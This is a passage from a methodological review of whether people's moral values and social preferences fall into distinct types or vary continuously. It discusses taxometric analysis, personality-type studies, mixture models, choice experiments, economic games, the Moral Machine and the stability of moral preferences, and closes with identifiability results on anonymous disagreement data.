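Skew is another clue, since a small group far from the majority gives the combined scores a long tail on one side. Kurtosis, which compares a distribution's tails with those of a bell curve, can also help, since excess kurtosis is 0 for a bell curve and about −1.4 for the averaged scores of the two groups. Neither is conclusive, because scores on a continuous dimension can also be skewed or flat-topped.

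A model fitted to the whole distribution can also fail to match the correlations. According to *On the relation between the linear factor model and the latent profile model* (2011), when scores follow a single bell-shaped dimension, a two-profile model fitted by maximum likelihood gets the variances right but underestimates the correlations between scales. Two profiles far enough apart to match the correlations would leave too few people in the middle, so the fitted profiles end up closer together. Adding another profile would account for some of the remaining correlation, which is one reason large surveys keep supporting more clusters.

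### Taxometric analysis

The psychologist Paul Meehl and his colleagues developed taxometric methods specifically to test for types, which Meehl called taxa. He wanted to know whether vulnerability to schizophrenia is something a person either has or lacks (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020, *Dimensions over categories*). The methods examine how the relationship between measures changes from one end of a scale to the other.

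One of these methods, MAXCOV, uses at least three measures of the supposed type. The researcher sorts people by their score on one measure and divides them into narrow bands. Within each band, the researcher calculates the covariance between two of the other measures, which is positive if people who score high on one tend to score high on the other. The researcher then plots these covariances from the lowest band to the highest and repeats the procedure, sorting by a different measure.

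If there are two types, nearly everyone in the lowest band belongs to the lower type. Within a type the measures are unrelated, so the covariance is close to zero. The same is true in the highest band. The middle bands contain both types, and there anyone who scores high on the second measure probably belongs to the higher type and will score high on the third as well. If a share $p$ of the band belongs to the higher type, and the types differ by $d_2$ and $d_3$ on the two measures, the covariance is

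$$p(1-p)\,d_2d_3$$

which is largest when the band is half and half. The curve therefore has a peak. With a bell-shaped dimension, the people in every band differ from one another in their true positions by the same amount, so the curve is flat. For the two populations above, which have identical correlations, the covariances are:

| Score on the first scale | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
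| Two types | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| One dimension | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

A rare type shifts the peak towards its own end of the scale, because the peak falls where members and non-members are equally common. If only a tenth of people belonged to the higher type, the peak would be 1.17 points above the midpoint between the types.

Real curves are less tidy. Skewed scores from a single dimension can produce a curve that climbs at one end, much like the curve for a rare type, and researchers used to judge the plots by eye. In 2007 Ruscio, Ruscio and Meron introduced a more systematic comparison. The researcher simulates artificial data that match the real data, once from types and once from a dimension, and draws the same curve for each. The comparison curve fit index is then

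$$\mathrm{CCFI}=\frac{d_{\text{dimension}}}{d_{\text{dimension}}+d_{\text{types}}}$$

where each $d$ is the typical distance between the real curve and a simulated one. If the real curve is 0.02 from the dimensional curve and 0.06 from the one for types, the index is 0.25. Researchers take values below 0.45 as evidence for a dimension, values above 0.55 as evidence for types, and anything between as ambiguous. In one set of simulations, averaging the index over several taxometric procedures gave the right answer 99.4 percent of the time.

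The method has two limits for studying values. *A Comparison of the Factor Mixture Model and Taxometric Procedures* (2008) points out that it assumes measures are unrelated within a type, which is false if members of the type differ by degree. The method also tests only one boundary at a time, so a positive result could show that committed traditionalists are a type, but not whether a population has five types or eight.

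### What taxometric studies have found

Haslam and colleagues collected 317 findings from 183 articles that used the index, counting each conclusion about one characteristic in one sample as a finding. Of these, 240 (76 percent) favoured a dimension, 53 (17 percent) favoured types, and 24 were ambiguous. The average index was 0.40 (95 percent confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42).

Studies without the index gave very different results, with 58 percent of their 185 findings favouring types. After controlling for subject matter, Haslam and colleagues report that a dimensional conclusion was 4.88 times more likely with the index. That figure must be a ratio of odds, not probabilities, because 42 percent of the findings without the index already favoured a dimension, but the change is still large. In a 2012 review, Haslam, Holland and Kuppens had already estimated that the true rate of types was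 14 percent, although researchers had claimed them in 38.9 percent of the findings covered.

The newer method could in principle be biased against types, especially rare ones. Haslam and colleagues doubt this, because larger samples gave slightly more dimensional results, and because findings on mental disorders were similar in clinical samples, where the disorders are common, and in the general community. The method also detects biological sex, which is already known to be a category. Sex was one of seven variables for which different research groups had replicated a type and most findings agreed. The others were alcohol dependence, intermittent explosive disorder, problem gambling, autism, suicide risk and pedophilia, most of which had been replicated only once.

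None of the 17 subject areas in the meta-analysis is moral or political values. The closest topics are in a category of other individual differences, which was clearly dimensional on average. Denson, Iyer and Lickel found that explicit prejudice varies by degree, and Beller and Bosse found the same for Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for gain. Most findings on religious fundamentalism favoured a type instead, but all the replications came from a single article, so Haslam and colleagues left it off their list. It deserves another test because religion was the main dividing line among Americans in the World Values Survey.

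These results justify assuming at first that values vary by degree, but they can't replace a test on values themselves, because a moral outlook may spread through a community in ways that anxiety or optimism does not.

### Four personality types

Personality researchers have debated this question in more detail. They usually describe people by five traits: neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. In 2018 Gerlach, Farb, Revelle and Amaral reported finding at least four types among more than 1.5 million people. Northwestern Engineering lists them as average, reserved, self-centered and role model. The team started with 145,388 people who had taken one questionnaire, then checked the result in three other datasets. Live Science's *Are These Four Personality Types for Real?* gives the sizes of those datasets as 410,376, 575,380 and 386,375 people.

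*On "New" Personality Types*, by Ones and Wiernik, describes a study in which researchers fitted a mixture of bell curves to people's positions on the five personality traits. This gave 13 clusters. The researchers then compared the clusters with a null model that kept the distribution of each trait but made the traits independent of one another. Only four clusters had significantly more people near their centres than the null model predicted.

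This procedure is stricter than those used in most studies of values, and it removed most of the clusters. But its null model treats traits as independent, and traits can be correlated in a population without types. Suppose two traits follow bell curves and correlate at 0.5. The density of people one standard deviation above average on both is then 61 percent higher than if the traits were independent, even though the distribution has a single smooth peak. The same null model would be easy to reject for the moral foundations, some of which correlate at 0.67.

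Traits can also be related in ways that a correlation does not capture. Katahira, Kunisato and colleagues (2020), in a commentary on *A robust data-driven approach identifies four personality types*, simulated two traits with a skewed, single-peaked joint distribution. The best-fitting mixture had seven components, and three of them passed the test for meaningful clusters. This happened only when the traits were both skewed and dependent on each other. The traits in the real data seemed to be both, though the commentary did not measure how much of the original result this explains.

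In *Reply to Katahira et al.*, Gerlach, Revelle and Amaral (2019) accepted that the mechanism exists but argued that skew alone could not explain their results. They divided people into 32 groups according to whether they were above or below average on each trait. Three of the four types each matched one of these groups, and those three groups were among the five most overpopulated, with more people than skew could explain. However, their comparison again treated the traits as independent, so it did not test the combination of skew and dependence that produced false clusters in the simulation.

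The reply also shows how hard it is to settle the question by comparing how well models fit. Even with 145,388 simulated people, a sample size few surveys of values reach, a test could only just distinguish the single skewed hump from a mixture of seven bell curves ($p$ = 0.012).

Freudenstein, Strauch and colleagues raised a different objection in 2019, after their reanalysis of the first dataset placed only 42 percent of respondents in one of the four clusters. Katahira and colleagues got a similar figure, 45.5 percent, from their population without types. According to Ulm University's *New "Matters Arising" in Nature Human Behaviour*, the critics urged practitioners to keep using dimensions to assess personality. In *Reply to: Four personality types may be neither robust nor exhaustive* (2019), Gerlach's team agreed that using the types for assessment would be premature but stood by the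 computational results, quoting the critics' agreement that the analysis reveals "four meaningful types".

Some of this dispute is about the meaning of "type". Gerlach, Revelle and Amaral say that they found regions with more people than expected, and that they never claimed everyone belongs in one. Such regions may well exist, but people also fall between them, so they are not types in the sense of groups separated by a gap.

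### Types and dimensions in one model

A factor mixture model allows both kinds of difference. For a member of component $k$, the score on question $j$ is

$$y_{ij}=\mu_{jk}+\lambda_j\theta_i+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

The average $\mu_{jk}$ depends on the component, while $\theta_i$ allows people within a component to differ by degree. The model reduces to an ordinary factor model if there is only one component, and to a latent profile model if $\theta_i$ is removed, so a researcher can fit all three to the same data. In a study of values, one component might be people who put loyalty first, with $\theta_i$ measuring how strongly they hold their moral views in general.

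Gitta Lubke and Michael Neale tested how well such comparisons work by simulating populations whose structure they knew. In their first study, which used numerical scores, the usual criteria selected the right model in more than 95 percent of comparisons when the classes were far apart, with only 75 people in each. Classes that were closer together required 200 people each. These conditions were favourable because the scores within each class had exactly the shape the model assumed.

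Lubke and Neale's second study used answers on five-point scales, as many surveys do. The comparisons were still good at rejecting a pure latent class model when members of a class differed by degree, but they were bad at detecting a second class. In samples of 400 people from a population with two classes and one dimension, the AIC detected the second class 23 percent of the time, and the other criteria favoured a single class. The results were no better with samples of 1,500. With ten questions, each extra class added 42 parameters to estimate, all of which the criteria penalized. When Lubke and Neale generated classes that used the answer scale in the same way and fitted a model that assumed this, the comparisons favoured the correct model about 98 percent of the time. They simulated only 30 datasets for each condition, so the percentages are rough.

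The classes in these samples were 1.5 standard deviations apart, after allowing for correlations. If the classes were equally large, even the best possible rule would misclassify about 23 percent of people. The classes would have no visible gap between them, so failing to detect one does not necessarily mean missing a type. Researchers can usually tell when a model without variation inside the groups is inadequate, as it was for the Canadian data on moral foundations, and this result is more useful for surveys of values.

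A factor mixture model can fit best even when its classes are only levels of one quantity. *The latent structure of ICD-11 Prolonged Grief* (2026) fitted all three kinds of model to surveys of 1,777 people in the United Kingdom and 950 in Ireland. The factor mixture model fitted best in both countries, and the researchers chose four classes. Classification entropy was 1.00, so the model assigned everyone to a class with near certainty. Even so, the researchers interpreted the classes as levels of severity and warned against treating them as discrete types. In the UK data, the BIC fell by another 652 points between four classes and six, so fit kept improving with more classes even though the model allowed for dimensions.

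De Boeck, Wilson and Acton, in *A conceptual and psychometric framework for distinguishing categories and dimensions*, offer a way to describe such results. Groups are more like categories if their members are alike and the groups differ in kind, and more like parts of a dimension if their members vary and the groups differ in amount. By this standard, high moralists, moderates and neutrals look like three parts of a dimension. Individuators are a better candidate for a category because they have different priorities, but they would also need to be alike, with few people falling between them and the rest. The framework treats being category-like as a matter of degree.

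### Whether the labels predict anything more

If types are real and important, knowing someone's type might tell us something that their scores on the dimensions do not. A researcher can test this by predicting an outcome $y_i$, such as a donation or a vote, from both:

$$y_i=\beta_0+\sum_j\beta_jx_{ij}+\sum_{k=2}^{K}\gamma_kg_{ik}+e_i$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is person $i$'s score on dimension $j$, and $g_{ik}$ is 1 if the person belongs to group $k$ and 0 otherwise. The question is whether adding the group labels to a model that already includes the scores improves its predictions for new people.

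Differences between group averages don't show whether people fall into distinct types or vary continuously. Greenway and colleagues found that individuators gave more to a charity run by Muslims than other churchgoers did, but the same difference could appear if giving rose gradually with the gap between people's individualizing and binding scores. The five clusters of Albers and colleagues predicted Europeans' answers better than demographics did, but demographics are much easier to outperform than people's positions on Schwartz's two dimensions.

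Even when the labels improve the prediction, the reason may be a curved relationship rather than distinct types. Suppose political activity rises with the square of a person's position on a single moral dimension, so that it is lowest in the middle and highest at both ends. If positions follow a bell curve, a straight line explains none of the variation in activity, while dividing people into three equal groups by position explains 22 percent. The labels would easily pass the test, although the population has no types. If the researcher added the squared score to the model, the labels would add nothing.

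A fair test therefore lets the dimensions have nonlinear effects and interact. Someone who scores high on both care and authority may behave differently from what the two scores would separately predict, and a profile label could capture that difference even if people vary continuously. The test can also miss real types. If two types differ in their average scores and behaviour depends only on the scores, the labels add nothing to the prediction. Incremental prediction is better evidence about whether a typology is useful than about whether its types exist. Ones and Wiernik similarly recommend that companies that find clusters in their personality tests check whether the clusters predict anything relevant to work, though they insist that people differ by degree.

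### The circle of values

Schwartz's claim that values form a circular continuum is about how values relate to one another. People could still cluster at a few points on the circle instead of being spread smoothly around it, just as the cars in a car park come in only a few colours even though hues form a continuous circle.

The same three profiles (social focus, personal focus and growth) may keep appearing because Schwartz's circle of values has two main dimensions, and three profiles are enough to reproduce the correlations they create. If people also differ in how high they rate everything, that adds a third dimension, and we would expect four profiles. Mixture models often find more because they also have to match the shape of the distribution.

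To test for types more directly, a researcher could calculate the direction of each person's priorities on the circle from their ratings and see where people are concentrated. If directions were evenly spread, every 60-degree arc would contain about 17 percent of people. Types would produce several crowded arcs with almost nobody between them. A single crowded region would not be enough to show that types exist. Most Europeans identify with treating everyone equally and few with being rich, so we should expect many people on the side of the circle that stands for concern for others, whether or not they form a type.

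Measurement error is a serious problem for this test, particularly for people with weak priorities. Suppose the error on each of the two dimensions has a standard deviation of 0.3. For someone whose priorities have a strength of 1.5, the typical error in the measured direction is about 11 degrees. For someone with a strength of 0.5, it is more than 30 degrees, enough to fill a narrow gap with misplaced people. Restricting the test to people with strong priorities would reduce the error, but it would also remove the people in the middle of the circle, who are most likely to connect the groups. The researcher would then have to show that excluding them did not create the gaps.

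### Where types may still exist

Political polarization is the most familiar reason to expect types. If people move towards two camps and the middle empties, a dimension can turn into two groups. Most existing measures of polarization don't test whether this has happened. For example, if two equally large bell curves were just about to separate into two humps, dividing people at the midpoint would reduce Desmet and colleagues' measure of antagonism by 68 percent. They found an average reduction of 68.5 percent with one component, but a population with a single hump could give the same figure.

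Parties are real categories in the sense that people join them and vote for them. But most of the disagreement over values in the American data is still within the parties, even though Democratic and Republican voters have recently become more divided.

Types could also plausibly form through social influence. Someone who leans slightly towards a moral community may make friends there, hear its arguments more often and adopt more of its views, while people in the middle feel pressure from both sides. Haslam and colleagues speculate that some of the psychological types they consider plausible arise through this sort of learning, with no separate biological cause. In *Kinds versus continua* (2016), Borsboom, Rhemtulla and colleagues discuss models of psychiatric conditions in which the same characteristic is continuous for some individuals and categorical for others. A similar model of values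 could describe a population in which most people vary by degree but committed members of a few communities form real types.

A single survey can't show such a process. Borsboom and colleagues suggest following individuals over time and running experiments. If a community pulls people towards a shared profile, those who start near its edge should tend to move in or move away, and few should stay at the edge.

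Small communities are also hard to sample. A strict religious community that makes up 0.5 percent of a country would contribute seven or eight people to a national survey of 1,500, too few for any of these methods to identify. If a researcher instead recruits 500 members and compares them with 500 university students, combining such different samples can create what the taxometric literature calls a pseudotaxon, a gap that doesn't exist in the population. A better study would also recruit people likely to fall in between, such as converts, former members and relatives who never joined.

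## Choice experiments and economic games

People can call every value important on a rating scale, but in a choice experiment they have to give something up. They rank values, decide which of two patients gets a kidney, or divide money with a stranger. Their choices show how much one consideration weighs against another, which is close to what a value profile describes. Whether people fall into types is as hard to establish from choices as from ratings, partly because people often reverse their answers.

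### Ranking values instead of rating them

If Anna, Ben and Clara had to rank the moral foundations instead of rating them, all three would put care and fairness on top. A ranking removes the difference in level between Anna, who rated everything high, and Ben, who rated everything lower. But it also hides how much stronger Clara's priorities are.

According to Soutar (2021), respondents call most items on rating scales important, which skews the scores and produces unexpectedly high correlations. Moors, Vriens and colleagues (2016) explain in *Two of a kind* that respondents who rank items cannot agree with everything or give every item the same mark. But ranking takes more time and effort than rating, and tired respondents may order the items arbitrarily or favour those near the top of the list.

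Best-worst scaling, which Jordan Louviere invented in 1988, makes the task easier. Respondents see a few items at a time and pick the most and least important. With four items, those two picks settle five of the six possible comparisons. *An Alternative Approach to Measuring Schwartz's Values*, by Lee, Soutar and Louviere, proposed the method for Schwartz's ten values. *An Examination of the Relationship between Values and Holiday Benefits across Cultures*, by Lee, Soutar and colleagues, compared it with ratings in four countries. Best-worst scaling produced more significant correlations between people's values and what they want from a holiday. *Schwartz Values Clusters in the United States and China* (2011), by Lee and colleagues, looked for groups of people with similar values in those two countries.

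When people are forced to rank items, moving one up pushes another down, so the ranks of four equally variable items have an average correlation of −0.33 even if people's feelings about them are unrelated. This matters for Inglehart's well-known question, which asks people to pick their country's first and second priorities from maintaining order, giving people more say in government, fighting rising prices and protecting free speech. Inglehart places people on a single scale from materialist (order and prices) to post-materialist (the other two). Hino and Imai (2008) argue that this single divide is an artefact of combining forced ranking with factor analysis.

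A mixture model for choices does not require a single scale. Moors and Vermunt fitted one to such rankings in *Heterogeneity in Post-materialist Value Priorities* (2007). A post-materialist class appeared whatever number of classes they chose, which is some evidence that it is a distinct type, though people at one end of a continuum could form an equally persistent class. The materialists divided into three classes with different concerns. Van den Bergh and colleagues later split these four classes of 21,468 Europeans into seven.

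Ratings and rankings may agree more than these problems suggest. Moors and colleagues asked people about work values twice, two months apart, varying whether respondents rated or ranked the items each time. Their model estimates each person's general tendency to rate things highly, so its classes reflect relative preferences. A large share of respondents showed similar priorities in both formats, such as putting interesting work above pay or the reverse.

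### Latent class logit and mixed logit

Many choice experiments describe each option by its features and vary those features between questions. Suppose someone deciding who gets a kidney gives each extra year of life a weight of 0.1 and each dependent child a weight of 0.5, so one child counts as much as five years. If patient A would gain ten more years than patient B, but B has one more child, A's score is higher by 0.5, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 62 percent chance of choosing A. If B has two more children, the chance is even. A researcher can estimate the weights from the answers to enough such questions.

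People differ in their weights, and there are two standard ways to model this. The latent class logit assumes $K$ types, each with its own list of weights $\beta_k$. The mixed logit assumes that weights vary continuously, with a distribution $f(\beta)$ that is usually a bell curve. The probability of person $i$'s series of $T$ choices is

$$\text{latent class: }\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_{it}\mid\beta_k),\qquad \text{mixed: }\ \int\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_{it}\mid\beta)\,f(\beta)\,d\beta$$

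If a latent class logit fits better than a mixed logit that assumes a bell curve of weights, it could mean that people fall into types rather than varying continuously, or only that their weights don't follow a bell curve. The mixed logit fits badly if many people ignore a feature altogether or if a few care about it enormously. A latent class logit can approximate either pattern with two or three classes.

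Greene and Hensher (2003), in *A latent class model for discrete choice analysis*, fitted a latent class logit and a mixed logit to New Zealand drivers' choices between types of road for long journeys. The latent class logit had more statistical support there, but they did not conclude that it was better in general.

### Why the best-fitting distribution is discrete

A researcher can avoid assuming a shape for the distribution of weights by searching all distributions, smooth or discrete, for the one that makes the observed choices most probable. In *The Geometry of Mixture Likelihoods* (1983), the statistician Bruce Lindsay proved that, under mild conditions, some discrete distribution fits at least as well as any other, and that it needs no more points than there are different patterns of answers in the data.

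The proof treats each possible list of weights as a point in a space with one axis per observed pattern of answers. The point's coordinates are the probabilities of those patterns under that list. A population that mixes several lists is an average of their points, and all such averages form a solid shape. The best fit must lie on the shape's surface, because from any point inside it the researcher could raise all the probabilities at once. In a space with $D$ axes, every point on the surface is an average of at most $D$ of the original points, so the best-fitting population needs at most $D$ types.

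The smallest number of types that fits choice data perfectly can depend on the length of the experiment, even when the population has no types. Suppose each person has a fixed probability of helping a needy stranger over a friend, and these probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If each person makes three such choices, a quarter will help the stranger every time, a quarter twice, a quarter once and a quarter never. Two equally common types, who help the stranger 21 and 79 percent of the time, would give the same figures. Matching the data takes three types if each person makes five choices, and four if each makes seven.

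In 1984, the economists James Heckman and Burton Singer used Lindsay's result to study how long people stay unemployed, without assuming a shape for the distribution of hidden differences between them. In their simulations, the method recovered this distribution poorly, though it estimated the rest of the model well. An unrestricted search would produce discrete groups whether or not real types exist, so evidence for real types has to come from another source.

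### Sharing money with a stranger

Economists have looked for types in games played for real money. For *The Many Faces of Human Sociality* (2018), Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk recruited 200 students from two Zurich universities, 174 of whom returned three months later. In each session the students made 117 choices between two ways of dividing money with an anonymous partner. For 78 of these choices, they had to imagine that the partner had first done something kind, such as giving up money to leave them better off, or something unkind. The other 39 involved no earlier act by the partner.

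The model assumes that a student wants to maximize

$$U=(1-w)\times\text{own payoff}+w\times\text{partner's payoff}$$

The weight $w$ can depend on whether the student is ahead of or behind the partner, and can shift after a kind or unkind act. Someone with weight $w$ will pay up to $w/(1-w)$ dollars to give the partner one dollar, so someone with a weight of 0.25 will pay up to 33 cents. Choices are also partly random, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

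Bruhin and colleagues excluded 14 students with very inconsistent choices and fitted mixture models with two, three and four types to the other 160. They judged the BIC unreliable for this purpose and instead minimized the uncertainty in people's assignments relative to the gain in fit over a single type. This criterion favoured three types in both sessions:

| Type | Share | Pays to give the partner $1 when ahead | Pays to give the partner $1 when behind |
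|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | About 40% | 86 cents | 19 cents |
| Moderately altruistic | About 50% | 15 cents | 7 cents |
| Behindness averse | About 10% | Nothing significant | Nothing; pays 78 cents to take $1 away |

The criterion cannot be applied to a one-type model, so it could not have ruled out types. The researchers justified using several types by pointing out that a model of the average student, who is mildly altruistic, fails to explain why up to a fifth of students paid to reduce their partner's income. That shows people differ, but weights that vary continuously could also be positive for most students and negative for some.

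Better evidence for three types is that their estimated preferences barely changed over three months, whereas those of the two-type and four-type models changed significantly. Individuals were less stable than the types. Bruhin and colleagues found that 121 of the 160 students, or 76 percent, belonged to the same type in both sessions. About 42 percent would have matched if membership had been random in each session, with the same share of students in each type. Among moderate altruists, 84 percent kept their type, as did 74 percent of strong altruists, which implies that at most about half of the small behindness-averse group did.

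A quarter of the students changed type between sessions, even though the model had assigned almost everyone to a type with near certainty in each one. Some may have changed their minds, but the model's certainty is also misleading. Suppose two equally common types choose the generous option 60 and 40 percent of the time. A student who chooses it in 62 of 117 games, or 53 percent, is close to the midpoint, yet the model assigns this student to the more generous type with 94 percent probability. This happens because the model treats every choice as separate evidence about which of two fixed types the student belongs to, and doesn't allow for a student who is in between. When Bruhin and colleagues estimated each student's weights separately, the weights for being ahead and behind bunched visibly around the three types, but those for reciprocity did not.

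Bruhin and colleagues also tested whether the three types could predict students' behavior in a different game, where they could repay a partner's trust at various costs. Personality and demographics explained 5.9 percent of the variation in behavior. Adding predictions from the three types raised this to 34.9 percent, and also adding each student's own estimated weights raised it only to 37.4 percent. The researchers conclude that the three types contain most of the relevant information.

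Groups cut from a smooth scale could do just as well, because individual estimates are noisy. Suppose people's true weights follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, and the estimates contain random error with the same variance. Using each person's estimate as the prediction of their true weight gives an average squared error of 1. Sorting the estimates into three equal-sized groups and predicting each group's average true weight reduces the error to 0.60, because averaging removes much of the noise. A continuous model that moves every estimate halfway towards the population average does better still, with an error of 0.50. A fair test of types would therefore compare them with a mixed logit, which makes this kind of adjustment, as well as with separate estimates for each person.

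### Beyond the student sample

Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023), in *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*, took similar games to 1,731 people broadly representative of French- and German-speaking Switzerland. Participants faced 12 situations with seven ways of dividing the money in each. In some situations they could pay to give the other person more, and in others they could pay to leave the other person with less. The researchers grouped people directly by their choices, using a relative of k-means that minimizes

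$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert x_i-\mu_{c(i)}\rVert^{2}+\lambda K$$

where $x_i$ is person $i$'s list of choices, $\mu_{c(i)}$ is the average of that person's group, and $\lambda$ is the price of each extra group. The researcher sets $\lambda$ instead of $K$, but a lower price gives more groups, so choosing $\lambda$ comes to much the same thing.

The study had four datasets, two from the 467 people who took part in both 2017 and 2020 and two from those who took part in only one of those years. The same three groups appeared in each dataset. Inequality-averse people (45 to 54 percent) paid to equalize incomes even when this only made a richer person poorer. Altruists (30 to 42 percent) paid to help those worse off but not to hurt those better off, and predominantly selfish people (10 to 24 percent) mostly kept what they could.

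The case for three groups is stronger here than in most value surveys. Going from two groups to three reduced people's average squared distance from their group by 0.12 to 0.24, but adding a fourth reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The fourth group had one member in two datasets and nine in another. In the remaining dataset, it split the inequality-averse into two similar groups. With only two groups, the algorithm merged selfish people with altruists in one dataset and with the inequality-averse in another. The three groups are also visible without an algorithm. When Fehr and colleagues plotted each person's most frequent choices, people gathered around the same three combinations in every dataset.

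However, choices can bunch even if the weights don't. Suppose it costs one franc to give the other person one franc. In the model above, someone who is ahead gains from each franc they give if $w$ is above 0.5 and loses if it is below. A person with a weight of 0.51 therefore gives until both have the same amount, as does a person with 0.90, while someone with 0.49 keeps everything. The 12 situations had different prices, which should blur this division somewhat, but choices may also bunch at an equal split because it is an easy rule to follow. The three groups may therefore be real types of behaviour even if no gap separates people's values.

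Among the 467 people who took part twice, the groups' shares changed only moderately: the inequality-averse went from 48 to 45 percent, altruists from 42 to 39 percent, and the selfish from 10 to 16 percent. As in the European surveys, steady shares don't show that individuals stayed in the same group. When people faced new choices, predictions based on the three types matched the exact option they chose 66.5 to 72.5 percent of the time, compared with 67.9 to 70.4 percent for predictions based on separate estimates for each person. *Social Preferences and Redistributive Politics* (Fehr, Epper and Senn, 2023) also linked the types to support for redistribution in Swiss national votes.

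The same types do not appear in every population. *The Missing Type* (Epper, Senn and Fehr, 2024) compared 815 members of the Swiss public with 65 students. Among the public, 51 percent were inequality-averse, 34 percent altruistic and 15 percent selfish. The students formed two groups, selfish (55 percent) and altruistic, and only one student mostly equalized incomes in both kinds of situation. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to age and education.

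These students came from the same two universities as those in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, which found no selfish type. The simpler explanation for the difference is the design of the games, though attitudes may also have changed between 2010 and 2018. Bruhin and colleagues designed their games to detect people who help only when it costs them little, and about half of their students fit that description. They suggest that earlier experiments had labelled such people selfish. If so, the moderately altruistic type in one experiment and the selfish type in another may largely be the same kind of people, who behaved differently because the cost of helping differed.

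The Swiss shares may not apply elsewhere. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2016) reports substantial differences between countries in altruism, trust, reciprocity and attitudes to risk and time, based on measurements of 80,000 people in 76 countries.

### The Moral Machine's three clusters

The best-known moral choice experiment is the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. Each dilemma offered two outcomes that killed different characters, for example an elderly pedestrian or a child. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. It estimated the strength of nine preferences, including sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

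The study's three clusters are groups of countries, although it is sometimes cited as evidence for three moral types of people. The researchers calculated the nine average preferences for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, then grouped countries with similar averages. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists mainly of Latin America and countries with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the other two.

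As with Inglehart and Welzel's map, a country's average shows little about how its residents differ. To look for types of people, researchers would have to group individuals by the choices each person made. But a session had only 13 dilemmas to cover nine preferences, so most visitors' profiles would be very imprecise.

### When people reverse their own answers

Assigning people to types assumes that they would give roughly the same answers a week later. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared repeatedly, with the patients and their features in a different order. In the larger of two studies, these pairs appeared twice per session, and 52 people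 answered enough questions to be included.

Stability was the proportion of times a person picked whichever option in a pair they chose more often. It was at least 99 percent for the three pairs on which almost everyone agreed, and 86 to 88 percent for the three controversial ones. This measure is generous, since a person who tossed a coin all 20 times would average about 59 percent. Only five of the 52 people never changed an answer. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong had earlier found that 8 to 20 percent of participants reversed their judgment about whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

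On the controversial pairs, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice (for example, 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1), which suggests that carelessness was not the reason for these departures. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to the patients' features. The closer two patients' scores were under a person's weights, the less stable that person's answers were (a correlation of 0.43 between the gap and stability), as the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

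Moral disagreement can be mostly persistent even when people sometimes reverse their answers. On one controversial pair, 53 percent of all answers favoured patient A, so two answers from different people would differ about half the time. The published stability figures imply that two answers from the same person would differ only about 20 percent of the time. Much of the disagreement on this pair was therefore persistent, and repeated answers let researchers calculate how much.

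Another result from the same study seems to point the other way, but some of the apparent instability is estimation error. The researchers fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed about 80 percent of the time, hardly more than models of two different people, which agreed 73 to 75 percent of the time. The comparison is uneven because each single-session model learned from about 60 answers, while the models used to compare different people learned from all of a person's sessions, or up to 600 answers. With only 60 answers, even models of simulated participants who always followed a fixed rule agreed just 88 to 89 percent of the time.

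The main consequence for typologies is that one answer is not enough to assign someone to a type. Suppose two equally common types favour opposite patients, and everyone gives their type's answer 86 percent of the time. A researcher who assigns people by one answer will get 14 percent of them wrong. Using the majority of three answers reduces this to 5 percent, and using the majority of five reduces it to 2 percent, if the errors are independent.

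Repetition helps less if people vary by degree. Those with nearly balanced priorities will keep reversing their answers, and a longer questionnaire will show that they are in the middle without giving them a type. Boerstler and colleagues add that some of these people may be indifferent, so their choices could change from day to day even if their views are stable. Close calls reveal the most about where someone draws the line between two patients, but single answers to them are also the least reliable.

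## Mathematical results: what comparisons can and cannot identify

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. If two different populations would produce exactly the same data, no sample size or algorithm can tell them apart. Whether this happens depends on what researchers ask and record. The kidney study could separate lasting disagreement from changes of mind because it recorded each person's repeated answers. It provably could not have done so with anonymous answers.

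### One anonymous answer per person

Suppose a large group of people compare answers A and B. Each person must choose one, nobody answers twice, and the choices split 50-50. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that this result fits three different populations. Everyone may be identical and choose at random. Half may always prefer A and half always B. Or people may have no preference and pick an answer only because the form requires it.

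The proof describes a population by three quantities, $\mu$, $\tau$ and $\alpha$. A choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and $m$ is the average answer a person would give if asked the same question many times. $\mu$ is the average of $m$ across people, and $\tau$, the persistent disagreement, is its variance. $\alpha$ is the share of answers that come from people with no preference at that moment. Saravanan and colleagues assume that these people pick A or B with equal probability when they have to choose.

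Anonymous answers reveal $\mu$, because the share choosing A is $(1+\mu)/2$. They restrict the other two quantities only to

$$0\le\alpha\le 1-|\mu|,\qquad 0\le\tau\le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

and every combination within these limits is possible. In a 70-30 split, $\mu$ is 0.4, so persistent disagreement could be anything from 0 to 0.84. As many as 60 percent of the answers could come from people with no preference, since 40 percent firmly choosing A and 60 percent tossing a coin also gives 70-30. Only a unanimous result leaves no doubt.

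These populations call for different responses from an AI developer, who might average out random answers, offer different versions of a system to opposed camps, and ask further questions where people have no preference. But if two populations produce the same anonymous data, any test that uses the data to tell them apart has two error rates that add up to 100 percent. A test that always detects opposed camps when they exist will therefore also falsely detect them whenever identical people choose at random.

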